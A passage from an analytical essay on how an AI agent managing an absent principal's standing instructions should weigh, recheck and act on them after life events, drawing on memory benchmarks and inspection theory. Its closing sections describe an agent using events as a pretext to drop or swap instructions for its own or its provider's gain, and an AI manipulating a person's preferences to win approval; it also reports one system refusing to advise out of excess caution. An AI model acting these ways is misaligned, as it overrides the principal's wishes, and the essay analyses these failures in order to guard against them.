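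The agent also cannot infer a person's wishes from where the money finally went. Nearly 60 percent of people who reported a charitable plan in their last interview left nothing to charity. Some had probably changed their plans, but James also points to property that passes outside a will and to gifts that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when no closer heir survives.

### Why people who write directives may be unusually stable

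Only about 7 percent of the Dutch population has a directive. Those in the study had also joined one of two associations concerned with the end of life, so they had probably thought about it more than most people and held firmer views. Van Wijmen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people with directives had more stable preferences than people without. One association's members are mostly non-religious and the other's are almost entirely religious, yet both groups reported similarly few changes. This suggests that preferences are stable among people with strong views of either kind, but it doesn't show how people with weaker views would respond.

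Many of them had also allowed for such events in advance. The same research group had earlier found that one reason people wrote a directive was the serious illness or death of someone close to them. A second bereavement may raise little that such a person had not already considered. Ana wrote her instructions because she was going away, and she may never have considered what she would want after her mother's death.

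Some of the apparent stability may come from people leaving the study. Anyone who gave up their membership in Right to Die-NL also left the study, and a person who had turned against euthanasia would have a good reason to do so. This would make the measured rate of change too low, as with donors who stop answering questionnaires.

The study also did not follow participants' wishes through their final illnesses, when doctors would have to act on the directives. Van Wijmen and colleagues cite another study in which 37 percent of patients changed their instructions about resuscitation near the end of life. Dutch doctors have a legal duty to respect a directive, so a late change that isn't written into it could have serious consequences.

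Writing preferences down doesn't appear to make them stable by itself. Murali and colleagues found two studies of whether earlier planning predicted later change. In one, patients who had already made plans were more likely to change where they wanted to die, and in the other, planning made no difference. People with directives may therefore have more stable preferences mostly because of who chooses to write one. Ana's agent can't assume that her instructions are equally durable just because they are in writing, and should treat a baseline of 0.005 a month as closer to a minimum than to an average.

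## Tests of whether AI systems notice that a wish has changed

An AI agent can raise its distrust of a wish after an event only if it notices the event and connects it with that wish. Ana's agent might read the death notice in month 10 and still prepare the next care payment an hour later. To test for this failure, researchers give AI models long simulated histories in which something in a user's life changes what the user wants, but the user never says so.

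### Choosing between an old preference and a new one

HorizonBench, which Li and colleagues revised in November 2026, has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's six months of conversations with an assistant are about as long as a 400-page book. When a life event changes a user's preferences, it changes two to five linked ones together. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. The model being tested must pick which of five replies best suits the user now.

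One of these users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen, not lecture, and she likes it when the assistant comforts her with an image of artisans restoring a temple mural. Over the next two months, the restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award, among other events. By November, she has come to prefer step-by-step plans to stories. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The possible replies are a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, a three-step plan, some reflective questions, a list of quick tips and an expression of sympathy. The three-step plan is the correct reply, and the story matches her outdated preference.

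Events like these wouldn't obviously make someone prefer plans to stories, so Li and colleagues checked 60 questions by showing three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7 percent of the questions, and all three did for 70 percent. Most of the questions therefore have a defensible answer, although these people didn't have to find the event among months of conversation.

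The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Scores this low are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so a reply that looks good without the history is usually wrong.

If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25 percent of them would match the outdated preference. The average was 29.2 percent, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of the 25 models. Most of the excess came from histories generated by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2 percent. It was 25.7 and 24.6 percent for histories generated by the two other AI models. The 25 models also did badly when preferences had not changed, averaging 27.9 percent correct, compared with 25.1 percent when they had. Most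 of their mistakes therefore reflect the general difficulty of the questions, which changed preferences increase slightly.

Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, varying what the models could see.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
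| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Neither model did better when given only the relevant conversations, which were those where the user expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or later expressed the new preference. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked almost as well. So the models' main difficulty was working out what the event implied, even when they had the evidence. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference on 76 of the 200 questions, which was more than half of its wrong answers.

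GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong when the user had stated the change. It must also have had trouble matching a reply to a preference it had been told about, so the test measures more than whether a model notices a change.

Ana's case is most like the 109 questions in which the life event was the only evidence of a change. On these, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2 percent, about the same as random guessing, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4 percent. The models scored higher, at 35.2 and 65.9 percent, when the user had later shown the new preference in conversation, but Ana's agent can't count on having such a conversation.

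The results for notes also suggest that an agent could do worse if it relies on summaries during a long absence. Li and colleagues told both models to record any preference that had changed, and why, but both still did worse with their notes than with the original conversations.

### Why searching the record misses the event

An agent with years of records can't reread all of them before each decision, so many AI systems retrieve only the stored messages most similar to a question, as measured by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning. Mei Ling's request for a confidence jolt resembles her earlier conversations about emotional support, but not a message about a fire. A search for Ana's charity gift would find her instruction, some receipts and the newsletters, but would probably miss her mother's death notice.

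Li and colleagues found that a keyword search returning ten messages retrieved the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of the questions, compared with 22.1 percent for messages drawn at random. When they replaced the full history with search results, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 42 percent, depending on the search method. Its accuracy was about the same, at 42.8 percent, when they gave it the ten most recent messages instead.

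To avoid this problem, an agent that learns of an event can search the recorded wishes for any the event might affect, without waiting for a question about one of them.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

In STALE, the benchmark that includes the cyclist's broken leg, Chao and colleagues distinguish two ways that news can undermine a record. In a direct conflict, the old and new information concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one part of the user's life undermines a belief about another part, as when the broken leg undermines the belief that the user cycles to work. The conflict between the death of Ana's mother and the care payments is propagated.

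The benchmark has 400 such conflicts, half of each kind, in histories of 50 conversations. Chao and colleagues put three questions to a model about each one. For a user with a leg in a cast, these would be:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user enjoys cycling to work, can you recommend a scenic route for tomorrow?
- I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there?

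The first question tests whether the model recognises that the old belief is out of date, the second whether it rejects a request that assumes the belief is true, and the third whether it acts on the new situation without a hint. The table compares the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with CUPMem, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, propagated | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, propagated |
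|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old belief still true? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| A request that assumes it is | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| A request that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2 percent. Some models showed a wider gap between recognising a change and acting on it. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, recognised 76 percent of the direct conflicts but acted correctly in only 39 percent. The AI model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240, but it rejected 7 of the 42 answers to the third question that the human graders had accepted, so the scores for acting may be slightly too low.

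The low scores on the second question are the most worrying for Ana's agent. A standing instruction is much like that question, because each scheduled care payment is based on the assumption that her mother is alive. An agent that could correctly answer "Is Ana's mother still living?" might therefore keep paying the bill after her mother's death.

A memory system can store news of a change without updating the old entry it contradicts. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the old entry it contradicted among its three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update. The old and new entries then both remained in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

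### Marking old entries when news arrives

CUPMem reviews old entries as soon as news arrives. A language model first extracts any change in the user's situation and files it under one of ten areas, such as health, work or transport. The system then looks for old entries in that area, in other areas that the change could plausibly affect, and in a small selection of everything else. For each entry it finds, a language model chooses one of four outcomes:

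- **Keep:** the entry still holds.
- **Stale:** it no longer holds, but stays in the archive as history.
- **Replace:** a new entry takes its place.
- **Unknown:** the old entry is no longer safe to rely on, but there is no reliable replacement.

When CUPMem answers a question, it treats only the current entries as true. It scored 68.0 percent on STALE using GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored 8.7 percent by itself. As the table shows, its weakness is acting on the new situation, where it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may partly reflect the small model, which scored 11 percent on direct conflicts and 1.5 percent on propagated ones without CUPMem. Chao and colleagues also note that a fixed list of areas limits what the system can track.

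If Ana's agent used these labels, it would mark the care payments as stale and keep the shares. After her new post, it might mark both the charity gift and the flat as unknown. But with the illustrative hazard ratios, confidence at month 24 is 0.631 for the gift and 0.468 for the flat. Giving both the same label discards that difference, and if the agent treated "unknown" as a reason to stop, it would end a gift that Ana probably still wants to make.

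### Returning to a changed plan

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study the reverse of Ana's situation, in which the agent goes away and, when it returns, has to decide which of its memories it can still use. In their example, an AI agent has planned a family's trip. While it is away, its teammates replace the hotel and the train time changes. Nobody cancels the planned pickup from the first hotel, but it no longer makes sense. The family's budget and their wish for a quiet hotel still hold.

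TRACE checks for such effects in two steps. A broad search pairs events with old memories they might undermine, and a second check examines each pair. In one set of tests, the search proposed 5,610 pairs and the check accepted 385. If the surviving memories don't cover what the agent needs for its task, TRACE either blocks the agent from returning or has it start with an empty memory.

Xiong and colleagues ran TRACE on STALE's 200 propagated conflicts with three different models, and compared it with five other ways of handling memory.

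| Model | Best of the five alternatives | TRACE | All three questions right with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% | 42.9% |

Even the best alternative, using Gemini 3 Flash, scored far higher than the 46 percent that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on propagated conflicts in the original study. The two studies organised the memory differently and used different AI graders, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the results show that 55.2 percent is no longer a good guide to what AI systems can do on this kind of test.

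In a comparison on 60 of the conflicts, CUPMem scored 80.6 percent and TRACE scored 58.9 percent, but CUPMem processed about four times as much text. Reviewing entries as news arrives may therefore be worth the extra processing for an agent with only a few important instructions.

Xiong and colleagues also describe two cases where TRACE failed. In the first, a user who had preferred familiar places and predictable outings later described exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. The user then asked whether to approve tickets for a six-hour tour with a rigid schedule. TRACE had both pieces of information but did not detect a conflict between them, and its answer still relied on the old preference.

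The second user had stopped carrying their own devices and worked on whatever tablet they could borrow. They asked whether to buy a $150 software licence limited to one machine. TRACE had correctly discarded the old information about the user's devices, but it declined to advise because it lacked details about the software and the user's finances. The information it had was enough to show that the licence was a poor fit. An agent can therefore fail by missing a change, or by noticing one and then being too cautious to help.

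### Following links between records

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows links from one record to the others that depend on it. If a hotel sells out, the system marks the earlier record of available rooms as "superseded". It marks a claim that relied on this record as "needs verification", and an earlier decision based on that claim as "historical only". Unconnected records stay active, even if they use similar words.

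Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 short cases of their own. It made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Its entire advantage came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true. In all 3 errors, PACMI detected the false assumption but gave an unsatisfactory answer.

These results give little evidence of whether PACMI could find the wishes affected by Ana's bereavement, because Wang and colleagues supplied the links between records. Ana's agent would have to work out for itself that the taxi account and the phone were for her mother. When the researchers stopped the system from following the links, its errors rose from 3 to 11 (p = 0.057, just short of statistical significance). The cases also contained no linked record that was still valid after the change, so they could not show whether the system would wrongly distrust such records.

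The experiment gives a good reason to keep old instructions on file, though. One alternative to PACMI rewrote its records whenever something changed, and it answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered 100 percent correctly. An agent that overwrites a wish would have no record of the original to return to if the change turned out to be temporary.

### What the tests reward

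None of these tests measures an agent's confidence. In HorizonBench, a model that barely favours the new preference over the old one gets the same mark as a model that is certain. Chao and colleagues' grader accepts any answer to the first question in which the model recognises that the old belief may no longer be valid, so 30 percent doubt and 99 percent doubt would both pass, but it fails a model that says it doesn't know.

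The tests also give little or no credit for asking the user. HorizonBench has no option to ask. In STALE, the grader fails vague answers to the third question and might fail a request for clarification too. PACMI's "needs verification" is the closest any of these systems comes to deciding to ask, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would then ask the user.

Another problem is that every STALE case contains a change. An agent could get full marks on the first kind of question by always answering "that may no longer be true." That agent would be useless to Ana, whose wish to hold the shares is unaffected by either event. HorizonBench is better here because 41 percent of its questions are about preferences that have not changed. But a model may get one of those questions wrong because it never found the preference, so a wrong answer is not clear evidence of needless distrust.

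Two other studies address needless distrust more directly. *PersonaMem-v3* treats an isolated sign that contradicts a user's established interests as noise, so an agent that abandoned a preference after one such sign would be wrong. However, its evidence is mostly social media behaviour, not life events. In a separate test by Xiong and colleagues, the returning agent's earlier answer was sometimes still right while its teammates promoted a wrong one, and sometimes out of date because the question had changed. Across three models, TRACE kept 93 to 98 percent of the valid answers and rejected 98 to 99 percent of the invalid ones. But exactly one of two answers was always valid, whereas an agent acting for Ana may face real uncertainty.

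### A test of calibrated distrust

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the wishes it rates as 0.8 likely to still hold do hold. To test this, researchers would need simulated principals whose wishes sometimes change after an event and sometimes don't. HorizonBench's generator already leaves preferences unchanged after 85 percent of life events. But when preferences change, a language model writes the event to fit the changes, so the model being tested could learn to recognise that kind of event. For a calibration test, researchers should choose the event first, then decide at random, with a known probability, whether each wish changes. The same death notice would then appear in some histories where the principal no longer supported the charity gift and in others where they still did.

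The agent would read each history and give a confidence for every standing instruction. Researchers could score each answer by its squared error:

error = (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a wish still holds and the outcome, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it has changed. Lower scores are better. The table applies the score to the charity gift six months after a bereavement. It uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which 24.4 percent of bereaved donors have changed their minds by then.

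| Agent's rule | Confidence in the gift | Average error if every wish in the test has changed | Average error if 24.4% have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bereavement | 0.852 | 0.726 | 0.194 |
| Triple the hazard for six months | 0.756 | 0.572 | 0.184 |
| Assume the wish has probably changed | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.494 |

The most distrustful agent appears to be the best by a wide margin if every test case contains a change, but it is by far the worst when the test has a realistic mix of cases with and without changes.

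Researchers who looked only at outcomes would need about 630 bereaved principals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first two rules. In a simulation, they can instead compare the agent's answer directly with 0.756, which they know is correct because they set the probabilities.

Researchers should check calibration separately for each combination of event and wish, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the average. If half of the donors were bereaved, an agent that always answered 0.804 would be calibrated over the whole group but too confident about bereaved donors and not confident enough about the rest. The tests should include principals who had no event and events with no bearing on the wish. Researchers could also present the same history with and without the death notice. Confidence that the principal still wants the care payments should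 drop sharply when the notice is included, and confidence about the shares should stay the same.

The agent should also answer at several points in time, because its confidence that the wish still holds should fall gradually after a bereavement but immediately after news like Ben's divorce filing.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to give the agent the baseline hazards and hazard ratios. If they did, the test would show whether the agent could apply them to a messy history. If they didn't, a low score might mean only that the agent disagreed with the designers' guesses about how people react to bereavement, and only data from real people could settle who was right. A small version of the test could use the 13-week survey behind HorizonBench. The agent would read a participant's first ratings and planned event, then estimate the probability that each rating would move by three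 points or more.

Finally, researchers could let the agent contact Ana at a stated cost and see whether it asks her about the flat, where it has real doubt, but not about the shares.

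## Deciding when to act, wait or ask

Suppose the next charity payment is due in month 16, six months after the death of Ana's mother. Let B be what the payment is worth to Ana if she still wants to give, and L what it costs her if she doesn't, both compared with making no payment. If the agent's distrust is q, paying is worth on average

(1 − q) × B − q × L

This is positive only while

q < B / (B + L)

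The right-hand side is the action limit. If Ana would mind an unwanted payment four times as much as she would value a wanted one, B is 1, L is 4 and the limit is 0.2. If we ignore her new post, the agent's distrust at month 16 is 0.244, which is above the limit, so the agent should stop paying. If her mother had lived, distrust would be 0.148 and the agent should pay. Distrust would reach the limit in month 22 without any event, but the bereavement brings that forward to month 14.

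The bereavement changes the decision at month 16 only if L is between about 3.1 and 5.8. If L is lower, the agent should pay whether or not Ana's mother has died, and if L is higher, it should stop in either case.

The hazard model can't supply B or L, so Ana has to. She may find it easier to name the limit itself, for instance by telling the agent to stop giving once it is less than 80 percent sure. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a limit of this kind for LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut's users could state how much they valued each outcome or set the limits directly.

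### What an answer is worth

If Ana answered conclusively, the agent would pay only if she still wanted to give. The value of her answer depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Below the limit it would have paid, so the answer saves an expected loss of q × L. Above the limit it would have stopped, so the answer rescues a payment worth (1 − q) × B on average. The value of asking is the smaller of the two:

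value of asking = min(q × L, (1 − q) × B)

This rises with distrust up to the action limit, then falls. With B = 1 and L = 4, it peaks at 0.8 when distrust is 0.2. The table uses these stakes for all of Ana's instructions and the earlier illustrative hazard ratios for both of her events.

| Instruction | Distrust, month 16 | Value of asking, month 16 | Distrust, month 24 | Value of asking, month 24 |
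|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay part of the care bill | Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Give to the local charity | 0.288 | 0.712 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| Keep the flat | 0.330 | 0.670 | 0.532 | 0.468 |
| Hold the shares | 0.148 | 0.591 | 0.213 | 0.787 |

At month 24, with equal stakes, the agent has most reason to ask Ana about the shares. It trusts that instruction more than any other, but asking is still worthwhile because its distrust is so close to the limit. It has least reason to ask about the care payments, the instruction it distrusts most, because Ana would almost certainly give the answer it expects.

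Asking also takes Ana's time, and reaching her costs money. The agent should ask only if the answer is worth more than the two combined, c. If c is 0.5, the agent should pay without asking while distrust is below 0.125, ask while it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and stop without asking above 0.5. LookOut also used two thresholds. It estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to arrange a meeting, then did nothing if it was below the lower threshold, asked if it was between the two, and opened the calendar if it was above the higher one.

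*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to requests with many possible meanings. A language model estimates how likely each meaning is, simulates the user's answers to several possible questions, and asks the best one if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test, the model had to guess animals for 1 point and diagnose diseases for 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule that asked whenever confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. Across all the tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

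*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had worse results with an adaptation of this method. The adapted method approved a question if the answer was likely to make the agent surer of what the user meant, whether or not that would improve the outcome. When it asked roughly as many questions as an agent with a simple budget for interruptions, its reward was 4.5 points lower. The estimated value of the questions it approved did not correlate with the value a judge gave them.

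Ana's instructions show how choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty can mislead an agent. For a wish that either holds or doesn't, a conclusive answer reduces uncertainty most when distrust is 0.5. At month 24, an agent using this measure would ask about the flat first, then the gift, then the shares, which is the reverse of the order in the table. *Ask2Decide*, a benchmark described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), avoids this problem by using an optimisation program to calculate how much each missing fact matters to the final decision.

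### When stopping does harm

So far, stopping has been neutral. That is roughly true of a gift, but the agent follows the instruction to keep the flat by leaving it alone, and giving up on that instruction could mean selling Ana's home. Let S be the harm of dropping an instruction that she still wants. The action limit becomes

(B + S) / (B + S + L)

Suppose keeping the flat is worth 1 to Ana if she still wants it and −4 if she would rather sell, while an unwanted sale is worth −19. The limit is then 20/24, or 0.833. At month 24, the agent's estimate of the probability that her wish has changed is slightly above 0.5, which is below the limit, so it should keep the flat.

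The value of asking also changes to min(q × L, (1 − q) × (B + S)). For the flat, this is 2.13 at month 24, nearly three times the value for the shares, which the agent could sell and buy back fairly cheaply. The ranking in the table therefore holds only if the stakes are equal.

An agent should keep following some instructions even when it has serious doubts that they still hold. For example, it should keep insuring the flat even if it strongly suspects that Ana wants to sell, because a wasted premium costs her little and she could lose the whole building in an uninsured fire.

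### Holding back while waiting for an answer

The agent may also be able to postpone the decision by putting each payment in a separate account and letting Ana decide when she returns. Suppose a late payment is worth 0.8 to her instead of 1, and setting aside money she no longer wants to give is worth 0. At month 16, this option is worth 0.8 × 0.756, or 0.60, compared with 0 for stopping and −0.22 for paying the charity.

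By the same arithmetic, setting the money aside is better than paying whenever distrust is above 5 percent. At the baseline hazard, distrust would reach that level in month 5, and the charity would then get nothing for 19 months. If the charity depends on regular income, so that a late payment is worth only 0.5, the threshold rises to 11 percent, so an agent that ignores the harm of delay will postpone payments far too often.

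If the gain and the loss are both proportional to the payment, paying half the gift has half the expected value of paying all of it, so paying either the full gift or nothing is at least as good. A partial payment makes sense if Ana would mind a large mistake disproportionately more than a small one. For instance, if the loss grows with the square of the amount, the best payment at month 16 is 39 percent of the usual gift, or 72 percent if her mother had lived.

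Horvitz recommends a different kind of partial action, doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. Ana's agent could similarly get the flat valued and collect the papers for a sale without putting the flat on the market.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting at once and letting the user correct any mistake. Acting first works well for an assistant whose user is in the room, but Ana might not discover a mistake for months, and she could never correct some mistakes.

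A slow reply also makes asking less valuable. At month 16, eight monthly payments remain, and a conclusive answer is worth 0.756 per payment, or about 6.0 in total if we ignore later changes of mind. If the reply takes three months, it can improve only the last five payments, and its value falls to 3.8. If the agent holds the other three payments until Ana replies, the value rises to 5.6, because the agent can still send them late if she approves.

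An agent that knows replies are slow should therefore write before it reaches the limit. When it learns of the death in month 10, it can predict that its distrust will reach 0.2 in month 14. If it writes in month 11, the reply should arrive about when it is needed. But Ana may change her mind after replying, so the agent should start lowering its confidence in her answer from the day she wrote it, not the day it arrived.

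### Faults that only an inspection reveals

Engineers make a similar decision when they choose whether to replace a working part before it breaks. Makis and Jardine (1992), in *Optimal replacement in the proportional hazards model*, worked out the best rule for a machine whose hazard of failure depends on its age and on measurements such as vibration or metal particles in the oil. Tian and Liao (2011), in *Condition based maintenance optimization for multi-component systems using proportional hazards model*, set out the rule in a convenient form. A planned replacement costs C, and a replacement after a failure costs C + K. If h(t) is the current hazard, the engineer should replace the part at the first inspection where

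K × h(t) ≥ d

The left-hand side is the expected extra cost, per unit of time, of leaving the part in service. The threshold d is the value that minimises the long-run average cost,

(C + K × Q) / W

where Q is the probability that the part fails before its planned replacement and W is the average time until it is replaced for either reason. Both depend on d. A low threshold throws away good parts, and a high one lets too many fail.

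Suppose a breakdown costs $8,000 more than a planned replacement, and a part's hazard is 0.01 a month. Leaving the part in place costs an expected $80 a month. If an oil test shows particles that triple the hazard, the expected cost rises to $240 a month. If the threshold is $150, the engineer should then replace the part. Tian and Liao report that mining companies, food processors and utilities have used software based on this approach.

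In *Optimal Replacement in the Proportional Hazards Model with Semi-Markovian Covariate Process*, Wu and Ryan (2011) turn the rule into a replacement age for each condition a machine might be in. The two stopping dates for the charity gift, month 22 without any event and month 14 after the bereavement, work the same way.

The replacement rule would fail for Ana if the agent copied it directly. The rule uses only the current hazard, because a machine that is still running has not broken down. The hazard for the gift returns to normal in month 16, so under this rule the gift would look as safe as before the bereavement, although there is a 24 percent chance that Ana has already stopped wanting it.

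*Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) contrasts a light bulb, whose failure is obvious, with a safety valve, whose failure only an inspection can reveal. A lapsed wish is like the failed valve, because the payments go through as usual and nothing seems wrong until somebody asks Ana. *Periodic inspection optimization model for a complex repairable system* (Taghipour, Banjevic and Jardine, 2010) calls such failures "soft" because the system keeps working despite them.

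For hidden failures, the main decision is how often to check. If each check costs c and the agent checks every x months, checking costs c/x a month. A wish that lapses goes unnoticed for x/2 months on average. With hazard h and a loss of k for each month of error, undetected changes cost about h × k × x/2 a month. The total is lowest when

x = √(2c / (k × h))

Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, minimise the same costs for a hazard that varies over time. They build on *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, which treats checks as a continuous rate instead of a list of dates.

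If c is 0.5, k is 4 and the hazard is 0.01 a month, the agent should ask Ana about the gift every five months. Under the limit of 0.125 for a single payment, it could wait 13 months, but asking sooner is worthwhile because one answer guides every payment until the next check. If a bereavement triples the hazard, the interval falls to 2.9 months. The frequency of asking rises with the square root of the hazard, so the agent has to ask only twice as often when the hazard is four times as high.

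Munford and Shahani instead proposed checking whenever the chance of a failure since the last check reaches a fixed level. This would make the agent ask three times as often while the hazard is tripled. Kaio and Osaki compared both methods with the exact optimum in an example and found that each method's cost was less than half a percent above the minimum. But the hazard in their example rose gradually, so the example doesn't show how well either method handles a sudden jump.

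Kaio and Osaki also consider inspections that can give the wrong result, and find that the first check should come after a longer interval than the later ones. The machine certainly works at the start, but after an inspection that finds no fault, it may still have one that the inspector missed. Ana's answers can be wrong too, since she may reply in a hurry or in a passing mood.

*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers systems in which symptoms appear some time after a failure, so either the symptoms or an inspection may reveal it first. Similarly, if Ana usually writes within a few weeks of changing her mind, the agent can ask her less often, and her silence after an event becomes evidence that she hasn't changed it.

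Tian and Liao's own contribution is a two-threshold policy for groups of parts at a remote site, where sending a repair team has a fixed cost. A part that passes the higher threshold justifies a visit, and the team then also replaces any part that passes the lower one. Ana's agent can do the same with its letters. Suppose a letter costs 0.6 and each question in it costs 0.05. At month 16, with the stakes in the table, the gift is worth writing about (0.712) but the shares alone are not (0.591). If the agent is already writing about the gift, it should also ask about the shares, because the extra question costs only 0.05.

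### How often Ana wants to be asked

Questions burden some people more than others, and the burden can grow with each needless one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants learn how much a user wants to be involved. Its benchmark, MemPABench, simulates four users with preferences on 14 matters, including how much the assistant may do without approval and how it should ask for missing information. These preferences can differ between work and private life. Over 99 sessions spanning four months, the users reveal them only through their reactions to what the assistant does.

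Each user also changes five preferences after something goes wrong. For instance, someone whose assistant sent a message too early may want to approve such messages from then on.

Assistants without any memory chose the right setting 49.6 percent of the time, barely better than the 45.2 percent expected by chance. Three memory systems that searched past sessions did no better. They tended to retrieve what the user and assistant had worked on, but not the user's objections to how the assistant had worked. An assistant that kept a file of notes and read all of it each time reached 59.2 percent, but it was right both before and after a change in only 25.4 percent of cases.

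The notes also led assistants to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, assistants with notes got both right in 14.4 percent of cases, compared with 21.8 percent for assistants with no memory. If Ana once told her agent not to bother her about small household bills, it could make this mistake by assuming the instruction also covered the charity gift.

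The assistants nearly always selected the correct preference when they were told it, but they didn't always follow it. Some users wanted the assistant to gather information through careful questions, but the assistants often asked too little and guessed the rest. So a note that Ana likes to be consulted might not be enough, and her agent may need a fixed rule that makes it ask.

The agent also has to decide which parts of its record to consult. *HabitusMem* defines the ideal memory as the one that gives the agent's decision the lowest expected loss, given what the history suggests about the user now. A well-established liking for gardening belongs in that memory when the user asks for a weekend activity, but not when they ask for a train ticket.

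Each HabitusMem record has four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations it applies to) and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted, meaning the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. For Ana's gift, the evidence could be her instruction and its date, and the scope could be monthly payments to one charity.

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems in its tests, both at answering questions and at carrying out tasks. But its equations only explain the design. When the system runs, a language model writes the records as text and doesn't calculate any probabilities. Like CUPMem's labels, the three statuses can't express degrees of doubt, so Ana's agent would have to store its distrust separately, along with B and L.

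### Events as a pretext

An agent that is allowed to doubt its instructions could misuse that freedom. If it disapproves of Ana's charity, or its provider would earn more from another use of the money, it can wait for some event and claim that her wishes have probably changed. It won't have to wait long, because most people experience a bereavement, a move or a health problem every few years.

With a limit of 0.2, an agent that wants to stop the gift at month 16 would not need to exaggerate much either. It would only have to claim that the bereavement roughly doubled the hazard for six months. Nobody could refute that with the available evidence, since the Dutch study of medical directives is consistent with a ratio of about 2. An agent that prefers to keep an instruction, such as one whose provider earns fees on Ana's shares, could just as easily claim a ratio of 1.

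One safeguard is to let an agent that distrusts an old wish only ask or hold back, and never replace it with a new one. The action limit supports this, because with the same stakes the agent should act on a new wish only if it is at least 80 percent sure of it. At month 16, the chance that Ana has dropped the charity is 24 percent. Even if half of the people who drop it would choose the hospice, the agent can be only 12 percent confident that she wants to give there.

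Some substitutions would pass this test. After the news of fraud, the agent was 0.88 confident that Ana would want to sell the shares. But that figure depends on the agent's own guess about why she held them, which is where a biased agent could most easily cheat. It would be safer for the agent to sell only if Ana had written down her reason or authorised a sale in such circumstances. Similarly, when HabitusMem prepares memory for a purchase or booking, it instructs its writer to keep the user's explicit past choices and not to replace them with inferred alternatives.

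This safeguard may force an honest agent that is right about the fraud to wait for a letter while the shares collapse. Ana can reduce that risk by giving the agent limited authority in advance, for example to move money from shares into an insured account but not to spend it.

Suspending an instruction can also defeat it. If an agent suspends the gift in month 14 and never reaches Ana, it has in effect cancelled the gift. Any suspension should therefore have an end date, and the agent should tell Ana about the suspension at the first opportunity. She could also name a friend to review suspensions that last more than a few months.

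It would also help if Ana or the provider set the hazard ratios and limits before any event happened, and if the agent logged every event it considered, including those it dismissed. A reviewer could then check whether the agent had treated a bereavement as a reason to doubt the charity but not the fees. If an event legally ends the agent's authority, the agent must stop, regardless of its level of distrust.

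### Influence over the principal's wishes

The calculations also assume that the agent observes Ana's wishes without influencing them. In practice, it chooses which news to forward and how to word its questions, and both can affect what she wants. "Shall I carry on with your gift as usual?" will probably get more approvals than "Would you still choose this charity today?"

Carroll and colleagues show how an AI system could gain an incentive to use such influence. They extend a standard mathematical model of decision-making so that the AI's actions can change how a person judges its later actions. In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new standards. If the AI is trained to maximise Bob's approval at each moment, and the interaction lasts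 more than two steps, its best strategy is to convert him.

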